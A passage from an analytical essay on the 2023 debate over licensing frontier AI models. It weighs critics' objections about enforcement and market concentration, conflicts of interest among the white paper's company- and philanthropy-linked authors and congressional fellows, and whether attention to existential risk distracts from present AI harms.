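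Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be a harmful activity, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This fits poorly with his argument elsewhere in the essay that thieves can copy models easily and will go to great lengths to do so. If he is right about theft, training a dangerous model creates a risk before any rule about its use can apply, and a thief is unlikely to follow that rule.

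Gans preferred to have developers register and then be liable for any actual harm. This would be easier on newcomers, partly because a start-up worth $20 million has far less to lose from a ruinous claim than Google does. Liability would therefore give the smallest developers the weakest reason to be careful. If the law made them buy insurance, the premium would be another cost of entry.

### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

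The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that governments couldn't enforce a licensing regime for long and that trying to would concentrate power.

They argue that people who intend harm won't apply for a licence, so the government would have to catch them, perhaps by making data centres report any customer who uses a great deal of computing power. That works only while training is expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. As the cost falls, the government has to monitor more computers in more countries.

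Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is Falcon, one of the most capable open models of the time. Its developers trained it on 384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, for 60 days, or 552,960 GPU-hours. Kapoor and Narayanan list hourly prices from $1.44 to $4.10, which gives a total of about $0.8 million to $2.3 million. They put the cost below $1 million because bulk customers generally pay less than the hourly rate. At the higher price, reaching that figure would require a discount of more than half, but a very large number of organisations could afford even $2.3 million.

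Falcon was not a frontier model, though. GPT-4 may have cost around $100 million, and a licence for the most powerful models would have covered its successors but not Falcon. If language models became cheaper at the same rate as image classifiers, a $100 million model would cost $10 million after about four years and $1 million after eight or nine. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's concession that licensing above a compute threshold might gain a few years at most. They think that is too little to justify the surveillance involved. A proponent could answer that a few years' warning before a dangerous capability becomes common is very valuable, provided the government uses the time to prepare.

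Kapoor and Narayanan list five risks of concentration. If thousands of apps run on one model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. If every employer screens CVs with the same model, an applicant may lose every job for the same reason. A few companies would set the limits of what people can say to chatbots, and their chatbots could shift opinions on a massive scale. Finally, the licensed companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders, which Kapoor and Narayanan count as regulatory capture.

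The first four are good reasons to worry about concentration from any cause, but weaker reasons to oppose licensing in particular, because GPT-3.5 already powered thousands of apps in 2023, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, when there was no licensing law. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that lobbying for licences can be seen as capture, but lobbying alone is not capture under Wei and colleagues' definition.

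An obvious reply is that the two main claims contradict each other, because a licensing rule that developers can ignore won't stifle competition.

Both claims can be true if they apply to different people. A US start-up with investors, a registered address and a cloud account will obey the law. A criminal with a stolen model won't, and a foreign developer may not have to. The blog post *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats* makes this point about trade, arguing that licensing would hold back the domestic rivals who comply and leave the foreign ones free. Guha and colleagues also think unlicensed development outside the United States would be particularly hard to prevent, even if allies adopted similar rules.

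Radio licensing excludes competitors even though some people evade it. While Wheeler was at the FCC, the agency shut down a pirate station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a transmitter. Such stations are cheap and keep appearing, but they reach only a neighbourhood and don't threaten national broadcasters. Wheeler expected "pirate AI" to work the same way, with free open models in place of the transmitter.

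On this answer, both claims hold in a weaker form. If law-abiding companies obey the rule, fewer developers could cause an accident. Accidents at respectable companies were among the main risks discussed in the white paper, and regulators know where to find those companies. Evasion is therefore a serious objection to licensing as a defence against criminals, but a fairly weak one to licensing as a check on OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

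The two claims also concern different models. Any given level of capability eventually becomes cheap and impossible to control, but frontier models remain expensive, so only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, with or without a licence. The extra concentration from licensing would come from excluding companies that can pay for a frontier training run but can't get approval in time. If there are few such companies, Kapoor and Narayanan's second claim is right in principle, but the effect would be small. Developers of open-weight models are the most likely to be excluded, because no safety test can cover what strangers will do to a model after downloading it.

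### Stronger rules without a licence

Some opponents of licensing still wanted more regulation. Wheeler called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea". He would have kept the new agency and the safety standards but dropped the licence. He would have applied the standards to every provider, because fraud and discrimination don't require a frontier model.

Wheeler's example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gives off a weak radio signal. The FCC limits such signals without telling manufacturers how to design a toy, and any manufacturer that meets the limits can sell one. This is closer to licensing than Wheeler suggests, since the toy still has to meet the FCC's limits, but the FCC doesn't choose who may make toys. An AI licence that an agency had to grant to every developer who passed a published test would have much the same advantage, although somebody would still have to design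 the test. Guha and colleagues explain why that is difficult. A crash test imitates a typical accident, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes training it.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, feared that a licence would demand too little. In The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* (2023), she predicted a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies point to their licence and carry on as before, without real liability when their systems go wrong. The AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI* quotes her observation that OpenAI asks for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above some threshold, which leaves out everything it already sells. Altman's testimony fits this description, since the licence he proposed would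 not have covered the models of May 2023.

Myers West described capture that weakens regulation, whereas Howard and Gans described capture that blocks entry. A licence that any company can get by ticking boxes keeps nobody out, so all three can be right about the same licence only if ticking the boxes is expensive. For example, a regulator could demand hundreds of pages of documents that nobody reads, which a large company can produce easily but a small one can't afford.

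Harder licensing tests would address Myers West's objection but strengthen Gans's. Keeping companies fully liable after they get a licence would also address Myers West's objection, without adding much to the cost of applying, and it would remove one of the main reasons for a company to want a licence that means little.

### Where the critics stand in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan developed their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being a separate species or a superintelligence. By November 2026 they had started a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani, who had worked on the article with Guha. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect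 that AI will automate AI research. They think people and institutions will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and that this slower adaptation will set the pace of change.

They still expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they want defences beyond making models safe and limiting who can have them. They consider society's resilience the most neglected of these defences. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They are also less relaxed than Howard was in 2023, when he wrote that "we have time" and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%.

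The four-month gap that Mozilla reports supports their expectation that capable models will spread. It doesn't show how well a licence would have worked, because no law stopped developers from publishing their models. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. The gap is also a problem for the alternative, because hospitals, banks and software companies would have about four months to prepare before a new capability reached open models, which is less time than most of them take to approve a budget.

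## The charge that company co-authors compromised the agenda's independence

The July white paper had 24 authors, eight of whom listed an AI company as their affiliation. Four were at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. A ninth, Yonadav Shavit, listed Harvard but did the work while he was a contractor for OpenAI. Counting him, OpenAI had five authors, more than any other organisation.

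Company employees made up a larger share of the six lead authors, who set the paper's direction, than of the full author list. Three of the six worked for OpenAI or DeepMind. The footnotes credit only three of the lead authors with writing and research: Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Some of the other 18 authors may have done no more than discuss a draft at a workshop. OpenAI also published the paper on its website.

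A note under the names says that being an author "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper" and doesn't commit the author's organisation. This is reasonable for a group of 24, but nobody can tell who wanted licensing and who merely accepted it. The authors thank 35 people for feedback, including critics such as Jeremy Howard, whose essay attacked the paper, and Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote the sceptical article on regulatory mismatch with Guha.

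### What would count as evidence of bias

The title page establishes that nine authors had a conflict of interest, since they stood to gain from advice that should have been impartial. Whether the advice itself was biased is a separate question, and the evidence needed to answer it depends on what critics think went wrong.

The simplest accusation is that the authors favoured their employers. Early drafts could help prove this if they showed company staff softening a clause. A consistent difference between the proposals of company researchers and those of similar researchers elsewhere could also help.

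*Controlling AI* (Marcus, 2023), which appeared a month before the white paper, allows a rough comparison. It called for government approval of any AI deployed at large scale, outside audits after release, and strong liability for companies whose products cause harm. It also called for developers to use copyrighted work only from providers who opt in. The white paper also supported outside scrutiny, but it reserved licences for future models, treated liability as a supplement, and left copyright out of its minimum safety standards. On all three points, it was easier on OpenAI than Marcus's proposal.

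Favouritism would explain that, but the paper's subject would explain much of it too. The paper was about severe risks to public safety, and copyright isn't one. Anderljung and Korinek, neither of whom listed a company affiliation, made much the same case by themselves in January 2024, so the main argument didn't depend on OpenAI co-authors.

Company researchers don't always side with their employers. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter stating that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that the signatories also complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside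 their companies. Such agreements make it harder to judge what company authors think, because those who disagree with their employer may have to keep quiet.

By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The statement is weaker evidence of independence than the 2024 letter because many of the employees were agreeing with their bosses. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive and several other senior figures also signed it.

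Critics also argue that shared funding and careers narrowed what people proposed. Researchers who depend on the same funder, and hope to work at the same few organisations, may reach similar conclusions without anyone telling them to. To show this, critics would need evidence of what was left out, which is much harder to find than a list of employers. Such evidence could include ideas that outsiders raised and nobody in the network took up, or grants refused to people who reached unwelcome conclusions.

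Critics also say that if companies know far more than anyone else about what their models can do, officials may learn to describe the problem the way companies do. This could happen even if every company employee were honest. To prove it, a researcher would have to trace an idea from a company to an official and show that the official would otherwise have thought differently.

### GovAI and its main funder

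Four of the white paper's authors, including two of the six lead authors, listed GovAI as an affiliation. GovAI began in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and became independent in 2021. Its largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. GovAI is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to direct charity and whose members often worry about existential risk from AI.

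The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* reports that Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, and that two smaller funders had given about $770,000 between them. In May 2023, two months before the white paper, Open Philanthropy recommended another grant for general support, which Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* lists as $3 million, a figure updated in 2024. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI between 2020 and February 2025, totaling about $13 million.

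Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that two authors listed as their affiliation. At least 14 of the 24 authors, including five of the six lead authors, had a tie to an AI company or to one of these two Open Philanthropy grantees. The exception among the lead authors was Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The title page lists the authors' employers but not the employers' funders, so readers could see the company ties there but had to look elsewhere for the philanthropic ones.

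Open Philanthropy has been candid about wanting to build a profession. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes paying for scholarships and supporting advice on AI policy careers. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) describes a chance for participants to "connect with a network of experts" while they do a research project. Any new field needs something like this, but junior researchers who learn from the same mentors may avoid proposals that those mentors and the funder would consider foolish.

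People in the network could still disagree about licensing. Schuett and Anderljung took no position on licences in their 2024 chapter. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whom the white paper also thanks, wrote on Twitter in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". If shared funding narrowed the debate, it probably did so earlier, by making catastrophic risk from the most capable models the problem everyone tried to solve.

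### Fellows in Congress

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, investigated staff whose salaries Open Philanthropy was paying. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI, and the senator's office would not say whether the fellow was helping with his licensing plan.

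Open Philanthropy had several ties to the companies that a licensing law would cover. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. The white paper thanks both men for feedback.

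Politico also found that the licensing idea had reached Congress before Altman testified. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people outside RAND and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk that month. RAND replied that the proposal wasn't final, that the money had no bearing on its recommendations, and that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

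This episode is more troubling than the white paper's author list, because the public could not have known where the staffers' ideas came from. It also weakens the claim that OpenAI invented licensing for its own benefit, since people with other motives were already promoting it.

Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it was "misguided" to think that the group, its funders or its grantees wanted money. He said the OpenAI grant bought no shares and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic most, giving smaller developers an advantage.

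Moskovitz's promise removes most of the personal motive, but Open Philanthropy would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. Levine's argument about costs holds for a start-up unless it wants to cross the threshold. A better defence is that Open Philanthropy had worried about catastrophic risk for years and would have wanted rules anyway. In that case its influence came from sincere belief, but it is still an open question whether a private funder should pay the people who help to write bills.

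Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not choose which offices fellows joined and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though the document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot himself came through the network that critics describe. He worked at OpenAI as a contractor, helped to launch CSET, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, and then founded Horizon with Open Philanthropy's help.

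In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes those companies' sharpest critics. He described Open Philanthropy as one funder among several. But Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

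Neither Politico nor the Examiner identified a clause that a fellow had written to suit a funder. The Examiner's closest example was Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Even if the fellow had drafted the whole bill, the motive would be unclear, because the bill would help American AI companies get chips and would also please effective altruists who want to keep those chips from China. The Examiner also found that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI, and that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

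AI companies were meanwhile paying for congressional staff more directly. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had recruited six new AI fellows for Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft and OpenAI, had suggested the programme to the head of the AAAS over dinner in July, and the fellows started in October. The AAAS said that the companies had no part in choosing or placing the fellows.

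Congress accepts such help because it has few experts of its own. Many people in Washington blame the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, told Bordelon that he once had to ask a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill because nobody in the building could. The experience made him "deeply uncomfortable", and he founded TechCongress, a fellowship programme that now takes no corporate money. Two-thirds of its fellows want to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third can, mostly because offices can't afford them. The Horizon Fellowship was still recruiting in 2026 for jobs starting in 2027.

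### What the senators heard

Altman's May 2023 hearing was the first of six on AI oversight that the same Senate subcommittee held over two years. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and looked for beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared.

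Leach found three beliefs, namely that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies have to lead it for the sake of American values. She argues that senators adopted these beliefs from the industry and often dropped the qualifications. Altman, for example, hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer but told the senators that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

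That example fits the accusation well, but Leach's illustration of the belief in inevitability doesn't. She quotes both Nvidia's William Dally and Senator Cory Booker saying that the genie was out of the bottle. Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from him. Both may have picked up a cliché that was common in 2023. Leach doesn't report how often each belief appeared or compare these hearings with ones at which companies did not testify, so her study can't separate influence from agreement.

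The size of the industry's presence is also uncertain. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts the share at ten of sixteen, but her appendix lists 21 people. It labels eight of them (38%) only as "tech industry". Five more have mixed or former ties, which raises the share to 62% if they are included. These 13 include Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, and Gary Marcus, so industry ties did not reliably predict what a witness would say.

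The hearings also didn't lead to the policy that the industry's account of AI implied. Blumenthal did dismiss a pause, saying it was not going to happen, and Leach attributes this to the belief that AI is inevitable. But he then proposed a licensing framework stricter than the one Altman had asked for. If company witnesses shaped his thinking, they influenced which options he took seriously more than how strict he was willing to be.

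Marcus had warned about this kind of influence after the first hearing. He was "really, really worried" about capture, and thought that big technology companies would probably write bad rules if left to write them alone. Having sat three feet from Altman, he thought him at least partly sincere, but he didn't think this mattered, because Microsoft reportedly had access to OpenAI's models and could race ahead whatever Altman wanted. Marcus asked for scientists, ethicists and civil society to be included alongside the companies, not to replace them. The white paper does fairly well by that standard, since 15 of its authors had no stated company tie.

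Outside input helps less if a company has already written the first draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* recounts that OpenAI published a complete framework on 2 June 2026, while Congress and the White House were looking for a federal approach. Other groups could criticise the framework, but they were then arguing about the topics OpenAI had chosen.

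### Disclosure, expertise and the other side's conflicts

Defenders of the white paper can fairly point out that its authors disclosed their affiliations, which let readers discount the advice accordingly. But readers can't easily tell how much to discount it, since the authors don't say who argued for what, and disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. A list of employers also leaves out a law firm's clients. Two of the authors were from the law firm Akin Gump, which OpenAI has since used for lobbying, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, though this doesn't establish that OpenAI was a client in July 2023.

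Some sceptics of regulation disclosed less. In 2024 Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect, such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. In October 2024 Bommasani and the co-authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", without naming the people or the companies.

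One of the other 12 authors was Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had complained to Politico a year earlier that Open Philanthropy's influence was "all kind of hidden". Nothing suggests that he knew about or approved of his co-authors' omissions, but the coincidence illustrates how common such ties are in the field. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

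Companies that want fewer rules also court congressional staff. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) described similar visits to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. A group with many AI lobbyists among its members, including lobbyists for OpenAI and the investor Andreessen Horowitz, paid for those visits.

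None of this clears the white paper, because one conflict of interest doesn't cancel another. But someone who dismisses the white paper because OpenAI employees helped to write it should be just as suspicious of a paper calling for more evidence, which a Meta vice president helped to write. Affiliations therefore can't settle the argument, and readers have to judge both papers on their reasoning.

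A stronger reply is that regulators need what companies know. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that technology companies generate and control the data researchers need to study their products, and also fund much of the research. In 2023, few people outside the leading labs had tested an unreleased frontier model. A white paper written without company co-authors might have been more independent but less accurate.

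But company staff can explain how models behave without also choosing the policy. They could have served as witnesses or reviewers and left the recommendations to others. Casper and colleagues suggest getting the information by law, so that government depends less on what companies volunteer. Their proposed rules would make developers register their most advanced models, report on risks, give independent assessors access and not retaliate against whistleblowers. However, the United States had no such law in July 2023, and the white paper was itself calling for one, so it had to rely on companies' cooperation.

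The white paper could still have been checked for bias, as RAND's *AI Security Priorities* (2026) was. Some of the RAND authors had financial or institutional interests in the subject. RAND gave independent reviewers a full statement of those interests and asked whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could have favoured the conflicted parties, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The white paper mentions no such instructions to the 35 people who commented on it.

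## The charge that existential risk distracted from present harms

A critic who trusted the white paper's authors and accepted licences could still object to their choice of subject. According to the distraction argument, attention to existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future) reduces attention to present harms, such as software that rejects job applicants because of their race, or a cloned voice that tricks a pensioner out of her savings. This is a causal claim that evidence could support or undermine, but almost nobody on either side offered any in 2023.

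### The argument as critics made it

Most of the well-known versions of this charge followed the one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May 2023. In June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called existential risk a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation had to solve. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies AI auditing, said the science-fiction story distracted people from "tractable areas that we could start working on today". In October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, objected that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

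Timnit Gebru was more suspicious of motives. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she spoke at RightsCon, a human-rights conference, in June 2023 and described the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. She also questioned the credibility of anyone who switched from praising AI to warning about it. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender connected the argument to the independence of research. They wanted AI policy to rest on science, and complained that too many AI publications came from corporate labs or from academics with disproportionate industry funding.

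The journal *Nature* sided with the critics in a June editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that if governments believe AI is all-powerful, they will race each other to build it, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. It also argued that talk of doomsday lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, so people with other concerns are heard less.

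Blake Richards and three co-authors gave the fullest account of how distraction might work, in a July essay for the magazine *Noema*. They wrote that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. They feared that extinction by AI would displace subjects outside AI, such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. That fear is reasonable, but limited attention doesn't determine which subjects get less of it. News about AI and extinction might replace news about AI and discrimination, or about something unrelated, such as football.

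Company executives used the argument too. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called debating extinction "an absurd use of our time", and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, didn't want futuristic predictions to crowd out "proximate challenges". Both companies build large models and might have gained if governments had dropped the idea of frontier rules. Anyone who suspects Altman's motives for talking about extinction has a similar reason to suspect Gomez's and Clegg's for dismissing it.

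### What has to be true for the argument to work

The critics were making at least four different claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false. Attention to existential risk might make the public worry less about present harms. It might lead funders to give less to the researchers and campaigners who work on those harms, and legislators to spend less time on them. Companies might also use the topic of extinction to escape rules on products they already sell.

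Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in numbered premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write proposals about future AI. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from real harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

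Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is the simpler explanation. It would have both attracted investors and made people more afraid of where AI was heading. They also point out that extra investment could pay for work on present harms.

The critics have better evidence of executives' prominence than Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of AI coverage in the *New York Times* in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. But executives had dominated policy discussions in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing dangers down, so the imbalance is probably due more to money and access than to warnings about extinction.

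Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing when they doubt that companies steer discussion towards the future. One of their examples is Google. In February 2024 it withdrew a feature of its Gemini model that produced historically inaccurate images of people, and its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". This shows that a company will respond to a scandal about a current product, but it is weak evidence of what the same company says to legislators when there is no scandal.

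Swoboda and colleagues make the distraction argument easier to refute by bundling four effects into one premise, although its proponents need to show only one. If politicians neglected present harms because they were busy with future ones, the argument would hold regardless of any effect on investment. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be "some" distraction, though perhaps not a significant amount. In their plausible example, someone worried about bias would spend money on cleaning a model's training data, which someone worried about a superintelligent machine might consider useless. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter.

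### Worrying about both

The philosopher Huw Price replied to the *Nature* editors in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He also had a stake in the subject. The article's 2023 preprint lists his past posts as academic director of two Cambridge centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His title is a slogan for the safety engineering rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

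Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed the agency's engineers, they put it at about 1 in 100. Seven people died on *Challenger*, and Price thinks a technology that might kill everyone should meet a much stricter standard. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit. Price argues that the editors of *Nature* would have had to be almost certain that many leading AI researchers were wrong to set the danger aside, and that the editors can't have had the expertise for that.

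This is a good answer to someone who says that existential risk deserves no attention, but a weaker answer to Raji, whose complaint was about what people can usefully do. Price's rule accounts for the size of a danger but not for whether money would reduce it. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to eight million expected deaths, which is worth worrying about. But if nobody knows how to reduce that chance, another million dollars might do more good if it went to people auditing a welfare algorithm.

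He accepts that time and money are limited, but says this is a reason for one community to deal with both kinds of risk, because specialists who ignore each other will waste effort. Governments will have to regulate both, and choices made about today's systems may limit what anyone can do about later ones. He calls the quarrel between the two camps itself "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

Some people go further and think the two worries strengthen each other. A voter who hears that AI might be catastrophic may become more willing to believe it is also unfair. The remedies overlap too. If a law lets outside auditors test a model, one auditor can look for racial bias and another for knowledge of pathogens. But an audit office with twenty staff still has to divide them between the two tasks.

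### Public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in sensationalism.

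In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various problems. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this combined two questions, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing. The last column is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines had made no difference, adjusted for the number of tests run. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

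| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
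| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If the distraction argument were right about public opinion, the ratings for immediate risks should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

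That fall deserves more notice than it usually gets, but it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distracting effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. The first experiment gives some support to the opposite theory, that the two worries reinforce each other, but that effect also weakened when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

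Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and that the immediate risks were more likely. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, probably because people use eight out of ten to mean "very bad". If so, the scale can't show whether they think the end of humanity would be much worse than biased software.

Opinion polls also suggest that people can worry about both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,000 responses about the use of AI in which 68% expressed concern about privacy and civil rights. The extinction statement's wording makes the risk a priority "alongside" others,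 though, so people could agree with it without choosing between dangers.

Hoes and Gilardi's title is broader than their evidence. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that debate about the distant future does not "automatically" make people less watchful about what AI is doing now. The control group had presumably already seen a year of news about AI and extinction in 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not of all the earlier coverage.

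A survey also can't show what legislatures or funders do with their limited attention. Respondents can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a Senate committee with ten free days for hearings has to divide those days between the two.

### Searches, newspapers and grants

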